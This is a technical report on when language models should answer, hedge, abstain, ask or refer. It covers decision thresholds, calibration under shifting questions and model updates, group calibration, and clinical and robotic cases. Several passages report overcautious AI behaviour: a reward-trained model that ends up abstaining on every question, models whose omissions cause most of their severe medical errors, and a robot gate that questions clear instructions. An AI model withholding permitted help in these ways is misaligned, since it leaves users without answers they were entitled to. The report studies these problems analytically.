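For the third requirement, Moon checked which answers the models withheld. Without the line, the models withheld more right answers on average than P(True) would have at the same coverage. This is weak evidence, because the result varied a lot between models and changed with the grading method. With the line, the few answers the models gave were about as accurate as the ones P(True) would have picked. In that format, the models seem to have chosen reasonable answers to give, but far too few at *t* = 0.5.

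A model can also score well without following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model in the study, averaged 0.33 points per question at *t* = 0.75 without the line, well above the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. But it abstained at similar rates at all three thresholds (40%, 36% and 37% of questions), and its usual behaviour happened to suit the middle one.

### The external gate on the same questions

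Moon compared the "I abstain" line with an external gate, which took each model's forced best guess and released it only if recalibrated P(True) was above *t*. A right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. The gain in the table is the average score minus the score for never answering.

| *t* | Coverage: line / gate | Share right: line / gate | Gain: line / gate | Gain with perfect selection |
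|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

The gate's coverage falls as *t* rises because a higher threshold can only remove answers. At *t* = 0.5 the gate was clearly better than the line, beating it for all 12 models. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods almost never answered. The gate achieved about 39% of the gain from perfect selection at *t* = 0.5, but only 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. These models gave too few answers that P(True) could mark as very reliable, and a better way of applying the threshold wouldn't have changed that.

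Those results favour the gate, because the recalibration labels came from the same collection of questions. Moon also fitted the calibration map on one question set and used it on the other. With a map from TriviaQA, the gate answered 29% of PopQA questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored 0.071 points per question below the "I abstain" line, which is worse than never answering. With a map from PopQA, the gate was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the line by 0.104 at *t* = 0.5. Errors in the map therefore do much more harm in one direction than in the other. A gate always applies the cut-off it is given, but its usefulness depends on having labels from questions like those it will face.

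Current frontier models may well follow thresholds better than the small models Moon tested. Moon's main results come from short factual questions, with the threshold varied in only one wording. On a version of SimpleQA, none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at *t* = 0.9 than at 0.75, unlike the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested. In three model families, the larger member was also more responsive when the prompt supplied a probability. But the frontier models of early 2026 still answered too often when errors were costly, and none of these studies tested the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. A developer who wants to rely on a stated threshold should first run the same questions at several values of *t*.

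### Training the model to follow the rule

A developer can also build the payoffs into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and the highly rewarded ones become more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, the model could in principle learn Chow's cut-off, λ/(1 + λ).

The results in Moon's review are mixed. Reinforced Hesitation, a 2025 method by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, produced models that beat an external threshold at high penalties, but each model was trained for a single penalty. One model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly when the penalty changed. In a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, decisions were insensitive to the threshold even after reinforcement learning with it in the prompt. Training therefore seems better at teaching a model one fixed cut-off than at teaching it to follow a cut-off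 given in the prompt.

Training can also go too far. Moon cites work from 2026 by Che and colleagues in which a model that could earn a reward by abstaining ended up abstaining all the time. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model answers a share *q* of questions and a share *p* of its answers are right, its average reward is

*q* (*p* − (1 − *p*) λ).

If a model's answers are correct with probability *p* = 0.30, and it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses λ = 3 points for a wrong one, each answer loses 1.8 points on average. If the model can't yet separate the questions it can answer correctly from the others, training lowers *q*, its probability of answering, for all of them. As *q* approaches 0, the model rarely answers, so it rarely gets a reward that would show some answers to be worth giving. When a logistic function sets *q*, the learning signal is proportional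 to *q*(1 − *q*), which makes it about 25 times weaker at *q* = 0.01 than at *q* = 0.5. Starting with a small penalty would avoid the initial push towards abstaining. At λ = 0.2, for example, the same answers gain 0.16 points on average.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with examples instead of rewards. In the examples, the choice to answer or abstain followed recalibrated P(True), with the rule stated at *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen. At 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 it answered 4%, 1% and 0%. After training on four thresholds, coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. This version did better than never answering at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75.

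Small changes to the prompt easily disrupted both versions. Placing "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at *t* = 0.75 to about 93%. A user could add that sentence and unintentionally switch off the abstention the developer wanted. The lack of improvement at 0.75 may be specific to this model, since the same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score at that threshold from −0.054 to 0.088.

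### Gate or trained policy?

The gate gives the developer more control than a trained policy does. A new cut-off takes effect immediately, different customers can have different cut-offs on the same model, and raising the cut-off never lets more answers through. A request for brevity may change the candidate answer or its confidence, but it can't change the rule. A trained policy may need retraining when the penalty changes, and the developer has to test whether it still works when the wording changes.

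The trained policy takes less computation to run than Moon's gate. It adds no call to the model and can abstain without first composing an answer, whereas the gate makes the model answer every question and then runs two checks on the answer. Both need labels, although a few hundred labelled answers gave the gate most of its benefit in Moon's test. The policy also has to be trained, so a gate takes less work to set up, but a trained policy may take less computation overall for a service with very heavy traffic.

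The gate is also easier to inspect, because it separates the confidence estimate from the cut-off. It can record, for example, that an answer had a confidence of 0.71 and the cut-off was 0.75. A trained policy produces only the reply, so if it abstains too often, the reply doesn't show whether its confidence is too low, its cut-off is too high, or it has learned to react to certain words in the prompt.

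A developer can train a model to know more or to estimate its confidence better, and still use code to compare that confidence with the cut-offs. If a service has stable questions and fixed penalties for wrong or withheld answers, a model trained to choose its own responses under exactly those penalties could do better than the code, as the results for Reinforced Hesitation suggest. For most other services, applying the cut-offs in code is the safer default.

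### The untested middle band

None of these five studies scores hedged answers separately. Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each answer, but they deducted as many points for a wrong answer given with 40% confidence as for one given with 99%. Kalai and colleagues say evaluations should be adapted to cover replies such as "I would guess". The closest existing parallel is certainty-based marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* used on 31 models.

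*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) makes the related objection that a threshold treats all responses on the same side of it alike. In its example, a multiple-choice question includes "I don't know" as an option. A model unsure of the right option can put its remaining probability on wrong options or on "I don't know", and the paper argues that a score should distinguish the two. This hedging is in the model's probabilities, though, where a reader wouldn't see it.

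Moon's consistency test would extend to three modes. One prompt could state the running example's payoffs, and a second could make both penalties five times as large, which raises both cut-offs. A model with fixed confidence might move from asserting to hedging or from hedging to abstaining, but never the other way. An external gate with one more comparison in its code passes this test automatically. A model that barely responds to one stated threshold is unlikely to distinguish between two, so a developer who wants a hedge band should let the gate choose the mode and use the model only to word the reply.

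## Do fixed cut-offs still work when the questions change?

A cut-off chosen on test data works well on more questions of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one half of a test set, and the abstention rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the intended rate on average. But users of a real service soon ask different questions, and developers replace models.

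Cut-offs derived from the payoffs are still right if only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. If a confidence of 0.90 no longer corresponds to 90% accuracy, the designer has to refit the calibration map but can keep the cut-offs. A new model version can change both how often each confidence level occurs and the accuracy at each level, so it needs a fresh check before release.

### A harder mix of questions

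Suppose users start asking harder questions, and in the invented set of 1,000 the number of answers at 0.95 drops from 300 to 100. There are still 200 at 0.85, and the rest are 300 at 0.70, 200 at 0.50 and 200 at 0.20, all calibrated. With the same cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.886, the total score drops from 330 to 195. No other cut-offs would do better, because neither the payoffs nor the calibration has changed.

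A cut-off chosen to meet an average error target is less robust to a change in the mix of questions. A system that asserts every answer at 0.85 or above and never hedges has a selective error rate of 9% on the old mix. On the new mix, it gives 300 answers and 35 are wrong, so the rate rises to 11.7% and misses a 10% target. As long as confidence is calibrated, the designer can calculate the expected error rate without marking any answers, by averaging 1 − *p* over the answers given.

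In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard school science questions, with a 10% error target, then raised the share of hard questions to one half. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials, compared with 11% in a test without the shift. Most of the misses were probably small, since the average error rate was 9.9%. They defined difficulty by the model's own score, so the shift changed the mix of scores but not the accuracy at each score. When they defined difficulty by another model's score, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31% of trials.

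### When a score no longer matches accuracy

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) published an early study of what happens when the questions change, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and an unfamiliar set, such as trivia or questions about news articles. At a score of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. With the payoffs used in this report, hedging at that score gains 0.30 per answer on SQuAD and loses 0.225 on unfamiliar questions, so no single cut-off on the raw score suits both.

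They trained a small classifier to predict errors from the model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. Its training data came from SQuAD and a set of unfamiliar questions different from those in the test. With this classifier, the model could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% using the raw score and 53.7% using a classifier trained on SQuAD alone. A perfect ranking would have allowed 74.9%. Training on unfamiliar questions therefore helps even if they differ from the ones users will ask, though it helped most when the two sets were similar.

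Accuracy at a given score can change even when the questions don't. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the target. Resetting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A prompt in formal academic language needed no change to the threshold. Long conversations can have a similar effect. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error rose over five turns for two of three frontier models, so a calibration map fitted to first replies may not suit later ones.

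Retrieved documents can also cause trouble. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages supplied didn't contain enough information. With no relevant passage, they answered at most 1% of questions. With a passage edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. A check against the model's answer from memory cut that to 13.3%, but the models then answered 33% of questions with good passages, down from 79%. Setiawan didn't test a calibrated gate, but one could fail in the same way if its designer fitted its calibration map only on answers from reliable documents.

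Recalibration also has limits. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. Of the 5% of choices Qwen3-0.6B was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong on banking requests and financial news. A new calibration map would correctly lower those probabilities, but the system would then abstain on nearly everything.

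### A selector that worked on one question set

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two external gates for Qwen3-14B, which answered short factual questions without any documents. Both gates judged the same candidate answers. The original gate used the model's P(True) score. The other used an add-on to the model that the researchers trained to recognise right answers, using 8,000 candidates for 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They then recalibrated each gate on another 500 TriviaQA questions.

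The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and, without refitting the maps, on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries. At a threshold *t*, a right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one scored −*t* and abstaining scored 0. The figures for the learned selector are averages over three training runs.

| Questions, *t* | Coverage: original / learned | Share right: original / learned | Average score: original / learned |
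|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40% / 41% | 77% / 84% | 0.048 / 0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% / 21% | 100% / 89% | 0.000 / 0.008 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21% / 15% | 37% / 54% | −0.060 / −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% / 4% | 0% / 66% | −0.002 / −0.008 |

Over both thresholds, the learned selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the selective error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all the extra coverage came at 0.85, where the original gate gave only two answers. The results at 0.65 are a fairer comparison of how well the gates choose which questions to answer, because both answered about equally often. There, the learned selector cut the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. Refitting the original score with the selector's 8,000 labels didn't improve the results, so the gain came from a better score rather than more labels.

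On NQ-Open, the learned selector averaged −0.012, better than the original gate's −0.031 but below the 0 that a system would earn by always abstaining. Yet its ranking was much better there too, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. The formula for the average score explains how both can be true:

average score = coverage × (share right − *t*).

AUROC measures only ranking, but the score depends on whether the released answers are right more often than *t*. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector released answers that were right only 54% of the time, because its map reflected accuracy on TriviaQA. Moon's gate lost points in the same way when its map came from TriviaQA and the questions came from PopQA.

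A calibration map fitted on NQ-Open would probably have stopped the losses by withholding more answers, but it might have left few to give. On a panel of 200 NQ-Open questions, the three trained selectors assigned confidence above 0.90 to 13 answers in total, and 5 of those were wrong.

The grading makes the result less certain. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. They then audited 150 responses; ChatGPT proposed a grade for each, and one person reviewed it. The audit found that 40 responses marked wrong were right, and it confirmed all 64 marked right. The corrections hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open they raised its score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. Since the audit covered only some of the responses and changed grades almost entirely from wrong to right, a full regrading might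 bring the score to zero or above.

The researchers also trained the model itself to answer or abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. Results varied too much between training runs to show that any of the design changes helped. Those runs took about 24 hours of computing time, compared with 2 for the selectors.

### A new model version

Like post-training, later fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable before its accuracy falls. *Continual Calibration* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a small labelled set for each task and refitting thresholds after every update.

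A developer can run the old and new versions on the same questions and count how often the mode changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes this measure for finding requests that need inspection, since a change from abstaining to answering may be an improvement. The count misses changes within a mode, such as when the old version asserts "1906" and the new one asserts "1905", so someone has to mark the new answers as well. To save work, they can mark a random sample, which is safer than marking only the answers that look suspicious because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably identifies the answers an update makes worse.

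Refitting after a model update can recover much of the lost performance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies models that grade other models' output. Isotonic regression on labelled examples raised Qwen's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.777 to 0.833. But thresholds set on a small sample can be unreliable. After Saeed and colleagues updated their smaller model, they set new thresholds using 160 labelled examples per task and a 10% error target. On financial news, the system then answered about 1% of questions and got 40% of those wrong.

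### Calibrated overall, wrong for some users

Confidence can match accuracy over all answers without matching it for any group of users. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.90. English speakers receive 800, of which 94% are right, and Italian speakers receive 200, of which 74% are right. In total, 900 are right, so the system looks perfectly calibrated at this level and asserts every answer.

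| Group | Answers | Share right | Payoff if asserted | Payoff if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 800 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Italian speakers | 200 | 74% | −0.30 | 0.21 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The Italian speakers would be better off with no answers than with these assertions. Separate calibration maps would move their answers into the hedge band and raise the overall average from 0.50 to 0.602 without changing the cut-offs.

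Separate maps are awkward when groups overlap, as when an Italian speaker asks a medical question. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. An algorithm finds a group and a confidence level with a large gap between confidence and accuracy, shifts those confidences by the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the squared gap. For the Italian speakers that is 0.2 × 0.16², or about 0.005. The process has to end because the score can't go below 0.

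The main difficulty is getting enough labelled answers. Estimating an accuracy of 74% to within 5 percentage points takes about 300, so 20 groups at five confidence levels could need 30,000, or fewer if the groups overlap. Using labels from other groups instead is risky. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a recalibration method based on token probabilities did well on familiar data, but it did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred from one mathematics dataset to another.

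Abstaining can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets. One involved detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may be untreated. If the classifier is confident in those errors, a higher cut-off won't remove them.

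On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the cut-off was raised until the model answered half the cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, a higher cut-off lowered the worst group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, but this training requires group labels.

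If confidence is calibrated within each group, raising the cut-off can't lower any group's accuracy, because the answers it removes are less likely to be right than those it keeps. A higher cut-off can still leave one group with far fewer answers.

Salem and colleagues tried a related remedy, setting a separate threshold for each group of questions with a shared one as a fallback. With Qwen3-4B, every group met the 10% error target, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. On a harder test with dozens of subjects, the system answered almost no questions. They grouped questions by difficulty and by subject, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect different groups of people.

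### Should the cut-offs vary?

Fixed cut-offs are easy to predict and audit, and they treat equally reliable answers the same way for every user. If the probabilities are miscalibrated for a particular topic or language, correcting them keeps these advantages. Changing the cut-off instead would hide the calibration error.

Different stakes are a good reason to vary the cut-offs. When the penalty for errors is five times as large, the ordinary pair scores 337.5 points less than the strict pair (0.882 and 0.975) on the original 1,000 questions. With the ordinary penalty, the strict pair scores 172.5 points less than the ordinary pair. A system that can't tell which penalty applies should use the strict pair once the chance of high stakes exceeds about one third. But a component that guesses the stakes of each question can make mistakes, and users may learn to phrase questions to get around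 it. A short list of question types, each with published cut-offs, keeps most of the benefit and is easy to audit.

Tightening cut-offs when the questions seem to have changed has a weaker record. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of test streams that missed the 10% error target from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that often matched none of the offered options, the small model's share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed answers without lowering the error rate among the rest. Using the stricter threshold for every input missed the target least often, but reduced the larger model's coverage by about 7 points. The team noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirming, but it favours a simple, cautious rule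 over a more complex adaptive one.

### What to monitor

The share of questions in each band is the easiest thing to monitor because it needs no labels. In the running example, the system is expected to assert 30% of its answers. With 1,000 questions a week, chance moves that share by about 1.5 points, so a fall to 24% would be a clear sign of change, but it wouldn't show whether the questions had become harder or the confidence estimate had shifted.

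Steady shares don't prove that the cut-offs still work, either. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each option was the right one, alarms based on confidence or on the content of the inputs caught at most 1% of cases. An alarm that counted how often the model chose each option caught 95% to 99%, after about 36 inputs. Open-ended questions have no fixed options, but a service could similarly count topics, languages and types of answer.

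Only marked answers can show whether confidence still matches accuracy. Suppose someone marks 200 randomly chosen assertions a week, expects 5% to be wrong, and refits the calibration map if 17 or more are. While the true error rate stays at 5%, this gives a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. If the rate doubles to 10%, each weekly check has about a four-in-five chance of catching it. The hedge band and any group large enough to matter each need their own sample.

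| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Band shares move, accuracy at each confidence level holds | New mix of questions | Keep payoff-based cut-offs and recheck any average error target |
| Accuracy falls at a given confidence level | Changed relation between score and accuracy | Refit the map on recent answers |
| Accuracy is right overall but wrong for one group | Calibration error within the group | Correct that group's probabilities |
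| Modes or answers change on a fixed test set | New model, prompt or settings | Mark the new answers and refit before release |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label data, recommends rerunning a fixed test set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops. The weekly sample is still needed to detect when users start asking about something else, because the questions in a fixed set never change.

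Abstentions need special treatment because users can report a wrong answer but can't report that a withheld answer was right. A designer who raises the lower cut-off after a month with many errors will therefore see no evidence for lowering it again, and a calibration map refitted only on released answers will have no data below the cut-off.

The gate should therefore store the candidate answer each time it abstains, and someone should mark a sample of these answers. In the running example, about 35% of the withheld answers should be right. If a new model version raises that to 65% but its confidence scores don't reflect the improvement, hedging those answers would earn 0.075 points each on average, and the only way to find this out would be from the marked sample.

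## What changes when a wrong answer can cause serious harm?

The payoffs used so far give every withheld answer a score of 0. That suits a pub quiz, but an unanswered medical question can delay treatment, and a case referred to a doctor uses time that another patient needs. Suppose that abstaining costs *k*, whether or not the withheld answer was right. A hedged answer now beats abstaining when *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than −*k*, so the lower cut-off becomes

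*L* = (*d* − *k*) / (*c* + *d*).

The upper cut-off stays the same because it separates two ways of answering, asserting and hedging. In the running example, *c* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.9, so a *k* of 0.3 lowers *L* from 0.60 to 0.40. On the 1,000 invented questions, the system should then hedge the 150 answers at 0.50. Each loses 0.15 on average, half as much as abstaining would. If *k* reaches 0.9, *L* falls to 0 and the system should never abstain, because abstaining loses as much as a hedged answer that is certain to be wrong.

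### Do high stakes favour abstaining?

Many designers assume that a system should abstain more often when its errors are more harmful. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support system at the bank Capital One that is based on the principle that a wrong answer is far worse than no answer. The formula supports this assumption when abstaining does no harm, because more harmful errors raise *L*.

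The conclusion changes if silence also becomes more harmful as the stakes rise. Suppose the harm from a hedged error (*d*) and the harm from silence (*k*) grow in proportion, while the value of a right answer stays the same. The lower cut-off then approaches 1 − *k*/*d* as the stakes rise. If silence does half as much harm as a hedged error, that limit is 0.50. The limit is close to 1 only when silence does very little harm compared with a hedged error.

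In medicine, abstaining is often unsafe. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for written advice. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following a model's recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, while doing nothing carried it in 37%. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, where the advice left out something the patient needed. A system that deletes every doubtful recommendation could therefore cause more of these omissions.

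The 37% measures the loss from abstaining only if nobody else answers. The doctors in these cases had a specialist to ask, so a model's abstention would only have delayed the consultation.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omission, gives similar results. It scored six models separately for harm from what they left out and harm from what they recommended. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, and no model's average for harmful recommendations exceeded 0.61.

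Other evidence shows models abstaining too little. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would defer or seek more information on 38 of 49 medical questions that researchers had altered. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes cases of both too little and too much abstention in a sample of 16 replies to patients. In one case, the clinician thought the model had committed to an answer before the illness had developed enough to identify. In another, the clinician read a hedged reply as a deferral and objected that the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation. So the designer can't decide whether a model should abstain from the seriousness of the question alone, and also has to consider what will happen to the person who gets no answer.

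### Errors of different severity

The probability of being right also doesn't measure how bad the possible errors are. Suppose a system is asked for two drug doses and has a 0.95 chance of being right on each. A right dose scores 1, a slightly wrong one scores −4 and a dangerous one scores −100.

| | Right | Slightly wrong | Dangerous | Average payoff if asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.65 |
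| Second dose | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.020 | −1.17 |

The system should assert the first dose and withhold the second, unless the penalty for withholding the second is greater than 1.17. No cut-off on *p* alone can separate the two doses, so the designer needs a probability *q* and a penalty *b* for each kind of error. The average payoff of an assertion is then *pa* minus the sum of *qb* over the kinds of error.

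Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors are harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract. Accuracy was 68.3% on all cases and 85.2% on the quarter where the classifier was most confident. Most of the gain came from recognising normal cases, and the classifier still missed 39% of the abnormal cases in that quarter. A clinic that cared mainly about missed disease would need a separate, stricter cut-off for "normal".

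### A robot that can execute, ask or refuse

Derner's CATWAY uses separate probabilities and losses to decide how a robot should respond to an instruction. Before the robot acts, a language model assesses whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. CATWAY then executes the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
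|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing a clear instruction loses 4. If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, with probability *p* of being clear, the average loss is 20(1 − *p*) for executing, *p* + 2(1 − *p*) for asking, and 4*p* for refusing. The robot therefore executes when *p* is above 18/19, or about 0.947, refuses when *p* is below 0.40, and asks in between.

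With all four conditions in play, the gate executes when the probability of "clear" exceeds

5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

An instruction with a 0.90 chance of being clear and a 0.10 chance of being infeasible passes this test, because 0.90 is more than 0.20. If it instead has a 0.10 chance of being unsafe, the sum is 1.8 because the possible error is much worse, so the robot asks even though the instruction is just as likely to be clear.

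Derner gets the probabilities by having the model classify each instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in one more reply. A logistic regression combines the ten votes and three ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and used it unchanged in every test. Each decision takes eleven model replies, compared with one for asking the model directly what to do.

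### Why ten identical votes are not enough

The ratings matter because the votes seldom differ. All ten agreed on 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting, depending on the model. Ten votes for "clear" can't mean a probability of exactly 1, so a gate that uses only votes has to leave some probability for the other conditions. The usual method adds a small number ν to each condition's count. With ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is then

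(10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν),

and each other condition gets ν / (10 + 4ν). Under the loss matrix, the robot executes if 10 + ν is greater than (5 + 2 + 18)ν, which simplifies to ν < 5/12, or about 0.417.

Every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote gets the same probability, so all of them fall on the same side of this limit. Calibration normally moves some answers across a cut-off and leaves others where they were, but here it can only move the whole group together, so either all of these instructions are executed or all of them are questioned.

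The fitted ν was 0.447 for one of the study's six model set-ups and 0.562 for another, and the vote-only gates built on these values never executed a clear instruction in any test. With 0.447, the gate lost 0.271 per instruction in new kinds of robot work. The next lower value Derner tried, 0.398, would have cut that loss to 0.039. The ratings remove this all-or-nothing choice because two instructions with the same ten votes can have different risk scores.

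### What CATWAY achieved

Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The tests covered household instructions, a factory assembly cell, a delivery robot and TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The table shows the average loss per instruction over the six combinations of model and reasoning setting.

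| Method | Household (441) | Factory and delivery (181) | TRUST-NAV (198) | Unsafe instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Set rule on votes | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Prompt stating the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Model writes a plan, no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3 |
| Prompt asking for an action | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1 |

CATWAY was significantly better than the last three methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 for the factory and delivery robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. Those three methods used no labelled data. The set rule, which acts only when the votes leave a single plausible condition, used the same household labels as CATWAY and did about as well outside the household. So the extra ratings were worth collecting mainly for familiar kinds of instruction and for protection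 against the vote-only failure.

The experiment couldn't show that CATWAY is safer than the plain prompt, because the plain prompt almost never executed an unsafe instruction. The tests contained 142 unsafe instructions. Across six set-ups, CATWAY executed none of them and the plain prompt executed one, in 852 decisions each. Nearly all of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding other mistakes, such as acting on an ambiguous instruction. It was also more cautious, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. The tests covered only decisions about written instructions, with no robot carrying them out.

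### When is a question worth asking?

Unlike a verbal hedge, a question can bring in new information and so change the probabilities. Derner shows that asking is worthwhile when the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from the decision made after the reply, is less than the expected loss from acting or refusing now, whichever is lower.

Suppose a robot receives an instruction that has a 0.75 chance of being clear and a 0.25 chance of being ambiguous. Executing it has an expected loss of 1.25, and refusing has an expected loss of 3.75. If asking a question carries a loss of 1 and the reply resolves the ambiguity, asking is the best choice. If the reply would still leave an expected loss of 0.30, asking has a total expected loss of 1.30, so the robot should execute the instruction without asking.

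Asking can also give a person the chance to insist on an unsafe instruction. In Derner's tests, a scripted user answered questions about unsafe instructions with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY still executed none of the instructions, but a version that used only two model replies per decision executed one after this confirmation.

Models don't necessarily ask useful questions. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. A model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

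Yang and Wu also compared the facts that Qwen requested with facts picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had requested and 57% of the time after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. A question that makes a system more willing to answer but no more accurate is worse than asking nothing, because it takes extra effort and increases the risk of a wrong answer.

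### Referring the case to a person

Referral is another middle action, and its value depends on the person who receives the case. If a reviewer is right with probability *h* and each review costs *r*, referring a case earns

*ha* − (1 − *h*)*b* − *r*.

With the running payoffs and a review cost of 0.3, referring a case to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.20. This is better than silence, so *k* is −0.20 and the lower cut-off rises to 0.73. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, the expected payoff is −0.55 and the cut-off falls to 0.23. The relevant accuracy is the reviewer's accuracy on the referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. If reviewers are scarce, each review also displaces another one, which raises the review cost, *r*.

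*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic system on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. The system gives a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. With a cut-off chosen to keep about half the cases, it kept 269 diagnoses (49.3%), of which 265 were right. It flagged 67 of its 71 errors for review.

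The flagged half therefore contained 210 right diagnoses and 67 wrong ones, so a clinician would have to check about three right diagnoses for each error. The system was right in 76% of these cases. In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 78% of a random sample of 290 similar admissions. If the flagged cases are harder than average for doctors too, a doctor working alone might do no better on them than the system. A doctor who can also see the system's reasoning and order more tests might do better, but a count of flagged errors doesn't measure that.

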